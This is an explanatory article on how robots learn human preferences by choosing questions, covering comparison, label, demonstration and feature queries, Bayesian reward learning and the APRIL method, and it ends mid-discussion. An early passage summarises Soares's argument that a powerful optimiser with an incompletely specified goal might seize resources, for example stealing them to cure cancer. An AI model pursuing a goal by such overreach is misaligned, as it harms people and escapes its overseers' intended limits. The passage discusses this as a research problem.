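# How robots choose what to ask: question types and active preference learning

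## Why a robot that learns what people want should ask questions

Active preference learning is a family of methods in which a robot learns what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask them. Usually the robot shows the person two possible behaviours and asks which one they prefer. The field draws on robot learning from demonstration, in which a person shows a robot what to do, and on active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner helps choose the examples it receives. Researchers have tried these methods on systems including simulated cars, robot arms and exoskeletons.

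The wider problem of building a machine that learns what people value and then acts on it is called value learning. Soares (2015) discussed hypothetical superintelligent systems in *The Value Learning Problem* and argued that people cannot write their goals down completely enough for a powerful optimiser, because it may push any variables the written goal leaves out to extreme values. For instance, an instruction to cure cancer does not rule out stealing the resources to do it.

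A household robot raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Nobody writes down how far from a laptop a mug of coffee should pass, or how much delay that distance is worth, and owners have different preferences. Roboticists usually represent these preferences with a reward function, a score for behaviour that the robot tries to maximise, and treat value learning as estimating that function from what a person does. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "value learning" in about this sense. It gives each value its own component of the reward and describes an agent's value system by the weights on those components.

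### What demonstrations leave open

Demonstrating a task is the obvious way to teach a robot, but it is hard work. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and many active methods still start from it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, mention arms with many joints and aggressive driving manoeuvres as things people struggle to demonstrate. In Cakmak and Thomaz's (2012) *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal by moving its arm. All their trajectories missed one valid way of pouring, which Cakmak and Thomaz attributed to the joints being awkward to move in that region.

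Choosing between two robot behaviours takes far less physical effort than guiding the robot's arm by hand. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared people who made such choices on a screen with an earlier group who had guided a real arm. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for those making choices and 31.7 for those guiding the arm. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but with twelve people in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

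People also demonstrate behavior they don't want from a robot. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites driving research by Basu and others which suggests that people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. If so, a car that copied its owner's driving would drive more aggressively than the owner wants.

Demonstrations can also be ambiguous because the teacher's attention is limited. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the distance to a nearby laptop varies between demonstrations. This could mean that the teacher doesn't care about the laptop, or that they care but were busy with the cup. The paper's model of a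 demonstrator gives each aspect of the task a weight (how much the person cares about it) and an attention level, but uses only the product of the two. When attention is near zero, every possible weight therefore fits the demonstrations equally well.

Even perfect information about a teacher's optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exactly how much ambiguity remains under each of the common models of a demonstrator.

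Some of that ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment, so the two rewards express the same preferences. (A reward that is constant everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can exclude it.) The ambiguity that matters comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value, somewhat less, a square y on the way. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that maze, but moving the walls can distinguish them. In one redesigned maze, the agent gives up on x, which is at least 11 steps away, and settles for y, which is at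 most 4 steps away.

Amin and Singh also simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. After seeing the agent's complete policy in a single maze, the best of the single-maze methods they tried was still wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. A learner that can design its own environments does much better in theory, since the number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The first stage of the algorithm that achieves this builds environments in which the agent must either stay in one state or move to another. The agent's action shows which state it values more, so the learner is in effect asking a comparison question.

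People who teach robots can rarely change the environment they teach in. Sadigh and colleagues stress that what the robot learns then depends heavily on which situations happen to come up. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that learns to merge from examples involving a few other vehicles, then meets an aggressive driver unlike any of them and causes an accident by sticking to the examples. Values can also be hard to learn because they are correlated in the data, as in a route-choice problem inspired by the Shanghai road network in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents*. If the fast roads are always the comfortable ones too, no number of ordinary trips will show whether a driver cares about speed or comfort.

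### Why asking helps, and why the question matters

More of the same data may not close these gaps. Merker and colleagues tested this with a real arm and twelve people, who all heard the four objectives beforehand, including keeping away from the laptop and from people. When the robot only requested further demonstrations, the learned reward got slightly worse on average, by 0.018 on a scale normalised to the range of rewards among the test trajectories. When the robot first named the aspect it was unsure about, the learned reward improved by 0.021. These effects are small, the experimenters made sure the robot always named the right aspect, and the learning algorithm weighted the targeted demonstrations specially. Still, the direction of the results fits the theory that new data help when they bear on what the old data left open.

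Active learning gives the learner some control over the information it receives. As Cakmak and Thomaz describe it, the learner makes a query, or a request for certain information, and the teacher supplies it. The robot might ask whether a motion was right, ask for a demonstration from a particular starting point, or ask whether some aspect of the task matters. In an earlier study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak et al. (2010) compared three interactive ways of teaching a robot with passive supervised learning. All three reached higher accuracy, needed fewer labelled examples to get an accurate model, and were more popular with teachers than the passive method. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz argue in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that a query also shows the teacher where the robot's model is uncertain, which can guide what they teach next.

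Comparisons have become the most heavily studied kind of question, partly because the alternatives have drawbacks. *APReL*, a paper by Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh on a software library for these methods, lists several: physically correcting a moving robot can be unsafe, spoken instructions lack detail about how to do the task, and numerical ratings demand more thought than a choice between options. Because a comparison is so simple, though, it carries little information. An answer to "A or B?" provides at most one bit, so ten answers can single out one possibility from at most 1,024 equally likely ones, and only if every question splits the remaining possibilities in half and the person never makes a mistake.

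A question that splits the possibilities in half is useful only if the person can answer it. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a car learning how fast its passenger wants to merge, with every speed between 20 and 30 mph equally likely at first. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would halve the range, but no passenger can tell these speeds apart, so the answer would be close to random.

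People also have limited patience for questions. Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people do not enjoy a constant stream of questions, and that teachers sometimes ignore a robot's question, particularly when they think it is a bad one. Soares raised a similar concern about far more capable learners. He argued that a safe learner has to identify what its training data tell it little about and ask its operators about those things. But a learner with no sense of what people are likely to care about could spend its first two weeks asking about wind patterns and elevation, and reach the important questions after the programmers had lost interest.

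### Rewards, answers and beliefs

To choose questions sensibly, a robot needs some way to calculate what an answer would teach it. The usual set-up has three parts.

The first is a way of scoring behaviour. A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run of behaviour: a sequence of states and actions. Features, φ(ξ), are numbers that measure aspects of the trajectory, such as how far the mug stayed from the laptop. Weights, w, say how much the person cares about each feature. The reward is the weighted sum:

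R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

This linear reward limits what the robot can learn, because the robot assumes that it already has the right features and needs only the weights. If it has no feature for noise, it cannot learn that the owner hates noise, however many questions it asks. Designers may write the features by hand, learn them from data or, as Merker and colleagues note, obtain them by giving a large language model a description of the task.

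Next comes a model of how people answer. Let Q = {ξ_A, ξ_B} be a question that shows two trajectories, and let q be the one the person picks. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability of each answer:

P(q = ξ_A | Q, w) = exp(R(ξ_A)) / [exp(R(ξ_A)) + exp(R(ξ_B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(ξ_A) − R(ξ_B)))]

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference in reward between the two options. If they are equally good, the person picks either with probability 0.5. A difference of 1 raises the probability of picking the better option to 0.731, a difference of 2 to 0.881, and a difference of 4 to 0.982. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, as in Amin and Singh's analysis, but multiplying the weights by a constant does have an effect here, because larger weights describe a person who chooses more consistently. Many papers therefore fix the size of w and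 multiply the reward by a separate coefficient, usually β, that represents the person's reliability. In the formula above, β is 1.

The last part is the robot's belief, b(w), which is the probability it assigns to each possible set of weights. After an answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b(w | Q, q) = P(q | Q, w) b(w) / Σ P(q | Q, w′) b(w′)

where the sum runs over all candidate weights w′. Weights that made the observed answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose some. For a second question, the new belief takes the place of the old one. This treats answers as independent of one another once the weights are fixed, so the model leaves no room for a person who grows tired or changes their mind halfway through. When the weights can take any value in a continuous range, the sum becomes an integral, and in practice the robot approximates the belief with a large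 set of sampled weights.

### A mug, a laptop and two possible owners

A small example shows how these parts work together. A robot carries a mug of coffee past a laptop. It scores two features, clearance from the laptop and speed, with higher scores meaning more of each. The owner is either careful and cares only about clearance, w = (1, 0), or hurried and cares only about speed, w = (0, 1). The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 in each, and it has three plans.

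| Plan | Features (clearance, speed) | Reward if careful | Reward if hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: wide and slow | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| b: close and fast | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |
| c: in between | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

Before any question, each plan has an expected reward of 2, so the robot has no grounds for preferring one to another.

Now the robot shows plans a and b and asks which is better. For a careful owner, a leads by 4, so the probability of the answer "a" is

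1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982

For a hurried owner a trails by 4, and the probability of the same answer is 0.018. If the owner does answer "a", the belief in "careful" becomes

(0.982 × 0.5) / (0.982 × 0.5 + 0.018 × 0.5) = 0.982

One answer raised the belief from 0.5 to 0.982 and the expected reward of plan a from 2 to about 3.93. The two values of 0.982 match because the robot began with equal belief in the two owners and the plans mirror each other. They would differ with other starting beliefs.

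A different question would have taught the robot less. If it had shown plans a and c, the answer "a" would have raised the belief in "careful" only to 0.881, because each kind of owner's scores for those plans differ by 2. Showing the same plan twice would have left the belief at 0.5.

Passive teaching can fail completely here. Suppose the owner demonstrates plan c, perhaps because it is the easiest path to guide the arm along. A careful owner and a hurried owner both give c a reward of 2. Under the usual model of demonstrations, in which each plan's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, both would demonstrate c with probability 0.117. The robot's belief therefore doesn't change, and ten more demonstrations of c wouldn't change it either.

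The model also allows for mistaken answers. About one time in 55, a careful owner answers "b", and the robot becomes 98.2% confident that it works for someone in a hurry. A second, correct answer to the same question would bring that confidence back to 50%.

### The loop

With only three plans, a person could pick the best question by eye. A real robot arm has a continuum of possible trajectories and perhaps a handful of features, so the robot has to search for its questions, and it does so in a loop:

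1. Generate candidate questions, either from a stored set of trajectories or by constructing new ones.
2. Score each candidate under the current belief, using a selection criterion such as the expected reduction in uncertainty about w.
3. Put the best-scoring question to the person.
4. Update the belief with the answer.
5. Go back to the first step, or stop if no remaining question is worth the person's time.

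Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm DemPref runs a loop of this kind, starting with a belief based on demonstrations. The robot subtracts a penalty from the information it expects each question to yield, and it stops when even the best question scores below zero. Like most such systems, DemPref is greedy, meaning that it plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is generally computationally intractable. The APReL library implements the parts of the loop as separate modules, so a researcher can, for example, change the model of the person without changing the scoring rule.

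## Label, demonstration and feature questions

The loop works with any question whose answers the robot can use, and a choice between two behaviours is only one option. Cakmak and Thomaz call the three types introduced earlier label queries (was this motion right?), demonstration queries (what should the robot do from here?) and feature queries (does this aspect of the task matter?). Georgia Tech (2012) gave an example of each when it announced the work:

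| Type | The robot specifies | The teacher supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | a whole motion | a yes or a no | "Can I pour salt like this?" |
| Demonstration | a starting position or some other constraint | a motion | "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" |
| Feature | an aspect of the task, and sometimes a value for it | usually a yes or a no | "Can I pour salt from any height?" |

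All three question types have precedents in active learning outside robotics. In the standard query, the learner picks an unlabelled example and asks for its category. A robot with only a few possible actions can similarly ask which one to take in a given state. This doesn't work for an arm that moves continuously, because no teacher can name the right motor commands for one position of the arm. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore had the robot ask about whole motions. Feature queries began as a shortcut in text classification, where the program asks whether a particular word is a strong sign of a category, instead of having someone read and label documents one at a time.

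### How an answer changes the learned skill

Cakmak and Thomaz ran their 2012 experiments without a learning algorithm, but they had already worked out what each kind of answer could do to one. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, take the case of a robot that learns to pour water into a cup from five demonstrations. The skill has three parts: the positions in which pouring can start, the positions in which it can end, and a rule for moving in between. The robot fits a bell curve to the five starting positions, and treats a new position as a valid start if the curve gives it a high enough probability. It does the same for the end positions. For the movement, it averages the velocities recorded in the demonstrations, and those recorded close to its current position x count for more:

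velocity at x = Σ K(x, xᵢ) vᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here xᵢ and vᵢ are the recorded positions and velocities, and K is a weight that shrinks with distance. This robot learns by imitation and has no reward function, so an answer changes which motions it treats as valid, whereas the answers in the mug example changed that robot's belief about the owner's weights.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of a label query. A robot has learned to pick up a mug from five demonstrations, in which its hand started 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 cm above the table. The mean is 10 cm and the standard deviation is 0.71 cm. If the robot accepts any start within two standard deviations of the mean, it will start between 8.6 and 11.4 cm. It then raises its hand to 16 cm and asks whether it can start there. If the teacher says yes, the mean moves to 11 cm, the standard deviation grows to 2.53 cm, and the accepted range becomes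 5.9 to 16.1 cm. This one answer makes the range more than three times as wide and also extends it downwards, to heights nobody has approved, because a bell curve is symmetric.

A "no" at 16 cm would not have changed the curve, because the robot fits it only to approved positions. Most methods for learning from demonstration have this limitation, because teachers rarely demonstrate what not to do. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest two ways to use a rejection. The robot can fit a model that gives approved examples high probability and rejected ones low probability, or it can keep the same model and steer later questions away from the rejected region.

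When a person rejects a whole motion, the robot has the harder problem of working out which part was wrong, which machine learning researchers call credit assignment. Say the robot grasps the mug, lifts it, carries it past the laptop and sets it down, and the owner says it was wrong. Any of the four parts could be at fault, alone or with others, which leaves 15 possible combinations. If the robot treats the entire motion as bad, it will learn to avoid a grasp that was fine. One precaution in the 2011 paper is to ask only about motions that start and end in positions the robot already considers safe, so that a "no" probably refers to the movement between them.

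In 2012 Cakmak and Thomaz proposed another remedy, the partial label query, based on how people ask questions. The robot performs one part of the skill at a time and asks after each part whether it is right so far. If the owner approves the grasp and the lift but objects after the third part, the robot should change how it passes the laptop. This can take up to four questions instead of one. They did not test the idea on a robot.

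Label queries also have a practical drawback, because the robot has to carry out a motion that may be wrong and could, for example, spill cereal on the table while trying to pour it.

A demonstration query gives the robot less control over what it learns. The robot can choose where its hand starts, move the target object, or drive some of its joints while the teacher guides the others, but the teacher decides the rest of the motion. However, one demonstration gives the robot a valid start, a valid end and all the velocities in between. The 2011 paper describes a case where the robot has learned that it may start pouring from a certain position, but its movement rule doesn't take it from there to a valid end. A yes/no question can't repair the rule, so the robot asks the teacher to show it how to pour from that position. It can also request part of a demonstration, for example by starting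 the motion itself and letting the teacher finish it.

Some demonstration queries that would suit an algorithm are awkward for people to answer. If the robot asks for a motion that ends in an exact position, the teacher has to move the arm somewhere else first, then aim for the target and perhaps miss it. A new demonstration can also be ambiguous in the same way as earlier ones. Someone who ignored a laptop in the first five demonstrations may ignore it again in the sixth.

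The robot can avoid that problem by using a feature query to ask about the laptop directly. The answer also changes the model along a whole dimension. If the robot asks whether height matters at the start of pouring and the teacher says no, it can immediately widen the range of starting heights instead of testing them one by one. If the teacher says yes, the robot should keep its next label queries close to the heights it has already seen, because the boundary between valid and invalid heights is probably nearby.

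Ten demonstrations of plan c left the robot's belief at 0.5, but one truthful answer to "Does distance from the laptop matter?" would identify which of the two possible mug owners it has. One answer is enough only because each owner cares about one thing. Asking whether a feature matters can show that its weight is not zero, but not how large it is. A more typical owner, who cares about both clearance and speed, would answer yes to a question about either, and the robot would still not know how much delay the extra clearance is worth.

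### What people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz guessed that the questions people ask would also be the ones they find easy to answer, so they studied human learners first. Twelve people learned four tasks from videos. The tasks were abstract versions of household jobs, to limit the influence of prior knowledge. Stacking coloured circles stood for making a sandwich, sorting objects by colour stood for doing laundry, and two ways of moving a block stood for salting food and for scooping and pouring. For each task, participants watched two demonstrations, which they could replay freely, and had to ask at least three questions. They then performed the task twice from new starting arrangements and could ask more questions while doing so.

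The sessions took about 25 minutes, and participants asked 40.6 questions on average, or about ten per task. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. The feature queries fell into four kinds, where f is a feature and f₁ one of its possible values:

| Kind of feature query | Form | Example from the experiment | Share of feature queries |
|---|---|---|---|
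| Relevance test | Does f matter? | "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" | 28% |
| Invariance test | Does f have to be f₁? | "The circle on the top, it has to be green?" | 35% |
| Value test | Can f be f₁? | "Can I do the motion without tilting this?" | 27% |
| Value request | What can f be? | "How far do I lower it?" | 10% |

The question types differ in what the robot learns from the answer. A "yes" to an invariance test rules out every other value, while a "no" means only that some other value is acceptable. A "yes" to a value test adds one permitted value. A value request can reveal the whole permitted range, but the robot then has to understand an open-ended reply, which was a serious obstacle in 2012.

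The 82% partly reflects the study's set-up. Participants had just watched two demonstrations and could replay them, so they had little reason to request a third. The figure therefore describes learners who have already seen the task done, which is usual in learning from demonstration but not universal. The category was also broad, covering any question about an aspect of the task in general terms.

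In a newer study, *Task Matters*, Hu, Hou and colleagues (2025) paired 14 learners with 14 teachers who knew the tasks. The learners had to organise a refrigerator and then mix cocktails the way their teacher liked. They saw no demonstrations and could learn these preferences only by asking. In the cocktail task, they asked many questions about quantities, such as "How much juice should I pour?", which Cakmak and Thomaz would call a value request. Open questions probably come more naturally to someone who has no example to check.

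The topics of the learners' questions also depended on the task. With the refrigerator, most questions were about where things go and what the teacher preferred, and nine of the 14 learners began with preferences before moving on. With the cocktails, only two did so, and ten kept returning to preferences as they worked. Everyone did the refrigerator first, so practice may explain some of the difference. Cakmak and Thomaz had seen no major differences in their three question types between tasks about a goal and tasks about a movement. The two results are compatible, because people can keep asking feature questions while changing which features they ask about.

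#### Yes/no questions and gestures

The learners in Cakmak and Thomaz's experiment preferred closed questions, and 81% of their questions were yes/no. The wording often showed which answer they expected. For example, "I turn it clockwise, right?" shows that the learner is fairly sure, while "Can I use other colors?" is neutral. One participant had already begun moving his other hand when he asked whether he could use either one.

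On average, 62% of a participant's questions involved some interaction with the environment. Label and demonstration queries require this almost by definition, since someone has to perform the motion or arrange the scene. Feature queries can be purely verbal, but 59% of them came with an action or gesture that showed which feature or value the participant meant. In 25% of feature queries, the participant pointed at, touched or held up an object. In 20%, they acted out a single value, for instance by lowering a block without tilting it while asking whether that was allowed. In 8%, they used a gesture to indicate something like a size, and in 6% they acted out several values, such as different grasps.

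Cakmak and Thomaz call this physical grounding. People used it in 74% of their questions when learning a movement and 46% when learning a goal, presumably because movements are harder to put into words. It is also useful to robots, because their features often have no everyday name. Instead of asking about keeping the orientation of the end-effector around the x-axis at 90 degrees, a robot can hold its hand at that angle and ask "Should I keep this orientation?" To ask about a feature without proposing a value, it can move back and forth along that dimension and keep everything else still, as the 2011 paper suggests.

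### What people think of a robot's questions

In the second experiment, 18 people taught three skills to Simon, a humanoid robot, by guiding its arm. They demonstrated each skill twice and then asked Simon whether it had any questions. It always asked two, which the researchers had scripted. For pouring cereal, Simon made label queries by performing one motion that tipped the box too early and another that was valid but that teachers were unlikely to demonstrate. For adding salt, it asked for demonstrations from two unusual starting positions. For pouring soda, it asked whether it should keep a certain orientation at the start and whether it could pour from different heights, and it showed several examples of each feature as it spoke.

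At the end, participants picked the best and worst question type on three measures. The table shows how many of the 18 people made each choice, and the average times.

| Type | Smartest: best / worst | Most informative: best / worst | Easiest to answer: best / worst | Time for robot to ask | Time for person to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 3 / 6 | 4 / 6 | 10 / 4 | 14.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Demonstration | 2 / 11 | 8 / 8 | 3 / 7 | 7.4 s | 24.1 s |
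| Feature | 13 / 1 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 7 | 9.6 s | 7.2 s |
| p-value for a difference | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.21 | | |

Participants chose feature queries as the smartest by a clear margin. They said these queries were more abstract and showed an understanding of the task's constraints, not just of trajectories. Label queries got the most votes for ease, with ten, but a split like that could easily arise by chance. One participant found the label question obvious but said the one about soda "actually made me think".

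The 7.2-second average for feature queries includes a few participants who had trouble understanding the question. The experimenter had to repeat it for them, and these cases took far longer than the rest. Cakmak and Thomaz think that language was part of the reason, since none of these participants was a native English speaker. Without them, the average drops to 4.1 seconds, close to the figure for label queries. These cases should still count when choosing a type of question for a household robot, because a question that some people don't understand at first takes them longer to answer in real homes too.

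The time the robot spends asking also counts if the teacher has to stand and watch. Adding the two columns gives 17.4 seconds for a label query, 16.7 for a feature query (13.6 without the misunderstandings) and 31.4 for a demonstration query. Label queries lose their advantage because the robot has to perform the whole motion before it can ask about it. These totals depend on how fast Simon moved and spoke.

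Yes/no answers were convenient but lost information. Seventeen of the 18 participants answered the label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for the feature queries. Some had more to say but saved it for the questionnaire because they doubted that the robot would understand. One participant said "yes" to Simon about a way of pouring, then explained afterwards that it would only work with a full box of cereal.

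The design of the experiment limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Each type of question was paired with one skill and two scripted questions, so the votes for feature queries may partly reflect the particular questions about soda. One of the two label queries was a deliberate mistake, which probably made label queries look less clever. Participants got no advance explanation of demonstration queries, and some needed a prompt from the experimenter, which may also have reduced the votes for that type. A robot that generated its own questions might also ask worse ones than the researchers wrote.

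Above all, Simon learned nothing from the answers. The only evidence on informativeness is participants' guesses, which conflicted. Eight people ranked demonstration queries as the most informative type and eight ranked them as the least. Their comments suggest that they understood "informative" in different ways. The recordings suggest that label and demonstration queries can both fill gaps in what teachers demonstrate. Simon asked about a valid cereal-pouring motion that no one had demonstrated, and its second request about salt started from a position unlike any the teachers had chosen. These examples show that scripted questions can cover cases the teachers missed, but not how much a learner would gain from the answers.

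### Advice for designers, and what learning algorithms gained

Cakmak and Thomaz advise designers to rely mainly on feature queries, though they warn that these are the hardest to generate automatically in a form people can interpret. Their fallback is label queries, which a robot can generate easily and people answer quickly. They recommend closed questions, but would like the robot to also understand answers such as "sometimes" and "possibly". They also suggest that the robot phrase its questions to show what answer it expects, and use its body to show what it means. Most of this advice follows from what they observed, but the preference for feature queries goes further than their data, which come from human learners' habits and teachers' impressions.

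Testing whether feature queries help a robot learn requires connecting them to a learning algorithm. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, Cakmak's doctoral thesis (2012), built label, demonstration and feature queries into a working learner. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) compared the three types on nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright". For a label query in this study, the robot arranges two objects in a simulator and asks whether the concept applies. For a demonstration query, the person arranges the objects and labels the result.

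For seven of the nine concepts, demonstrations taught the robot much more than the same number of label queries about random arrangements, because random arrangements rarely showed these concepts. Two objects placed at random are rarely one above the other, for example. For these seven concepts, the random arrangements contained only about eight positive examples for every hundred negative ones, while the simulated demonstrations contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples. "Near" and "forward" were the exceptions, because random arrangements often produced positive examples of both.

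Feature queries improved learning for all nine concepts, whichever other query type they were combined with. Bobu and colleagues used three: whether the concept concerns a single object, whether absolute or relative position matters, and whether size matters. Each answer let the robot drop inputs it didn't need. This is the best support so far for Cakmak and Thomaz's advice. Three questions were enough to improve learning, whereas the robot needed hundreds of labels. But the robot still had to learn the concept itself from examples.

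Labels compare better with demonstrations when the user's time is counted. An expert user could label 100 arrangements in two minutes but needed ten minutes to create 100 demonstrations. When the robot's label queries mixed random arrangements with ones near the edge of its current concept and variations on rare examples, it could reach 80% accuracy after about 500 labels, or ten minutes of work. Well-chosen label queries can therefore compete with demonstrations, which Simon's questions couldn't show because they were scripted.

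All the answers in this comparison came from a simulation with access to the true concept. In a separate test, learning still worked when 1–10% of the labels were wrong, though Bobu and colleagues point out that people may not make mistakes at random. The simulated demonstrations were also unusually good for teaching because they always balanced positive and negative examples.

### Features that people recognise

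Later work supports Cakmak and Thomaz's warning about interpretability. In *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz asked crowd workers in 2016 to tick the features that would help a robot tell kitchen objects apart. The list had 16 entries taken from the robot's image processing, including the aspect ratio of a box drawn around the object. For unpacking groceries, the features people chose worked about as well as those selected by a simple statistical method. For emptying a dishwasher, they worked worse on average than using every feature. The list left out much of what people knew about telling the objects apart. When asked what else would help, they named features such as weight, material and whether the object had a handle.

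The same three researchers got better results two years later. In *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration*, 30 people could select or reject 84 features in groups such as "size". With 12 training examples, features chosen by people led to more accurate sorting of groceries than features chosen by an algorithm, but with 100 examples the two were about equal. An algorithm has to find the relevant features in the data, and 12 examples contain little evidence. Naming features was the most effective method when the features were intuitive, although Bullard and colleagues had expected people to do better by picking good examples. In three further tasks, people selected useful features only when those features meant something to them.

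Language models have since made it easier for a robot to find features with ordinary names. Merker and colleagues' robot named the aspect it was unsure about before asking for demonstrations. To find that aspect, they first gave a language model a description of a mug-carrying task and eight candidate features, and asked whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. This removed distractions such as the distance to an apple. The robot then looked for a remaining feature that varied more between demonstrations than expected if the teacher were controlling it, such as the distance to the laptop, and told the teacher it was uncertain about that feature.

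That request combines a feature query with a demonstration query. Because the robot has told the teacher which feature to attend to, it can give that feature more weight when it learns from the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to demonstrations that people had given without such an explanation, the differences between the methods were no longer statistically significant. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the weighting, though people's behaviour changed too. After hearing the explanation, people overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while after only watching the robot's attempt, they often misjudged which feature was the problem. People did not clearly prefer the explanation. Five of the 12 chose it as their favourite, five chose watching the robot, and two chose no guidance. Their reported workload was about the same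 in all three cases.

A robot can also make a demonstration query more informative by requesting particular feature values instead of a starting position. *Give Me an Example Like This* (2024) tested this in three simulated navigation tasks. The learner identified the values that would be most informative given its uncertainty and asked for a demonstration that had them. It matched the expert's behaviour much sooner than learners using the other methods tested, and human demonstrators spent less time and reported a lower workload. As long as the teacher can produce what the robot asks for, such requests reduce the teacher's freedom, which Cakmak and Thomaz saw as the main weakness of demonstration queries for the learner.

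People find some questions easier than others, even with familiar features. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) describes a robot that asks questions when it isn't sure which object a person wants. The robot finds the attributes that would best separate the candidates, then asks about the one easiest for people to answer. For example, it asks about colour when there are several toys. It identified the right object more often than a standard vision-language model, whose questions mentioned several attributes at once and got lower ratings from users.

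A robot that asks questions of any type takes over some of the teacher's work of keeping track of what it still has to learn. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *EgoAsk*, with 18 participants, that the robot's questions made this less of a burden. A robot can also mix label, demonstration and feature questions. In *Towards Intelligent Arbitration of Diverse Active Learning Queries*, Bullard, Thomaz and Chernova found that several strategies for mixing the three made learning more efficient than using only one type.

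A robot learning a reward function can use comparisons to learn the trade-offs that feature queries leave open, because an owner choosing between two trajectories must weigh clearance against speed. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) therefore added feature queries to comparisons and treated both kinds of answer as evidence about the same reward function. In simulation and with real users, the robot learned faster from the combined questions than from comparisons alone.

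## How APRIL picks the next behaviour to show

Comparisons also suit an expert who can neither write a reward function nor demonstrate the task. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considers this problem in swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots have to achieve something together. An engineer may know what the swarm should do without knowing what each robot should do, and can hardly act out a single robot's part. Simulators help less than usual, because the computation needed grows faster than the size of the swarm and the real robots differ slightly from one another. But the engineer can still watch two attempts and tell which was better.

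The 2011 paper built a complete learning method on such judgements. A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, changed one step of it, the robot's choice of what to show next. The name stands for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning. (Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a system learns to behave so as to maximise a reward.)

### Show, rank, retrain

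A policy is the rule by which a robot turns its sensor readings into actions. In preference-based policy learning, the policy is a small neural network, and the robot improves it in a loop:

1. The robot runs a policy while the expert watches the resulting trajectory.
2. The expert ranks the trajectory against earlier ones.
3. The robot fits a reward function to all the rankings so far. It then tries out new policies by itself, scores them, and picks one to show next.

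The expert sees only a small share of the policies the robot tries. In a maze experiment, the robot tried 70 policies by itself for each one it showed the expert.

To fit the reward function, the robot uses a ranking support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for learning from ordered pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the mug example, and the SVM finds the weights by solving this problem:

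minimise F(w) = ½‖w‖² + C Σ sᵢ

subject to w·φ(better trajectory in pair i) − w·φ(worse trajectory in pair i) ≥ 1 − sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0

If every sᵢ is zero, the better trajectory in each pair must lead by at least 1. Many weight vectors may satisfy that, and the SVM picks the shortest. A short vector can produce a lead of 1 only if it points well away from every direction that would contradict an answer, so the shortest one fits the expert's answers by the widest margin. When the rankings conflict, the SVM has to violate some of them, and the slack sᵢ allows this with a penalty set by C. The result is a single best guess at w, whereas the robot in the mug example kept a probability for each possible owner.

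### Parameters and behaviour

Akrour and colleagues expected that learning a reward as a direct function of the policy's parameters, the network's connection weights, would work badly. A tiny change in one parameter can make the robot turn left at an obstacle instead of right, and so change the rest of the run. Experts judge what the robot does, so policies with nearly identical parameters can deserve very different scores.

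The robot therefore searches for policies in the space of parameters but learns the reward in a space that describes behaviour. A designer supplied the mug robot's features, such as clearance and speed, but the swarm robots had to make their own from raw sensor and motor readings. At each time step, the robot compares its current readings with the clusters it has stored. If the readings are further than a threshold ε from every cluster, it starts a new one. Each feature is the share of time that a trajectory spends in one cluster. For instance, a robot that spends 600 of 2,000 steps driving through open space and 1,400 pushing against a wall has the features (0.3, 0.7).

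This description requires no knowledge of the task. When the robot finds a new cluster, every earlier trajectory gets a zero for it, so the old rankings remain usable. However, time shares do not record the order of events, and the number of clusters can grow exponentially as ε shrinks.

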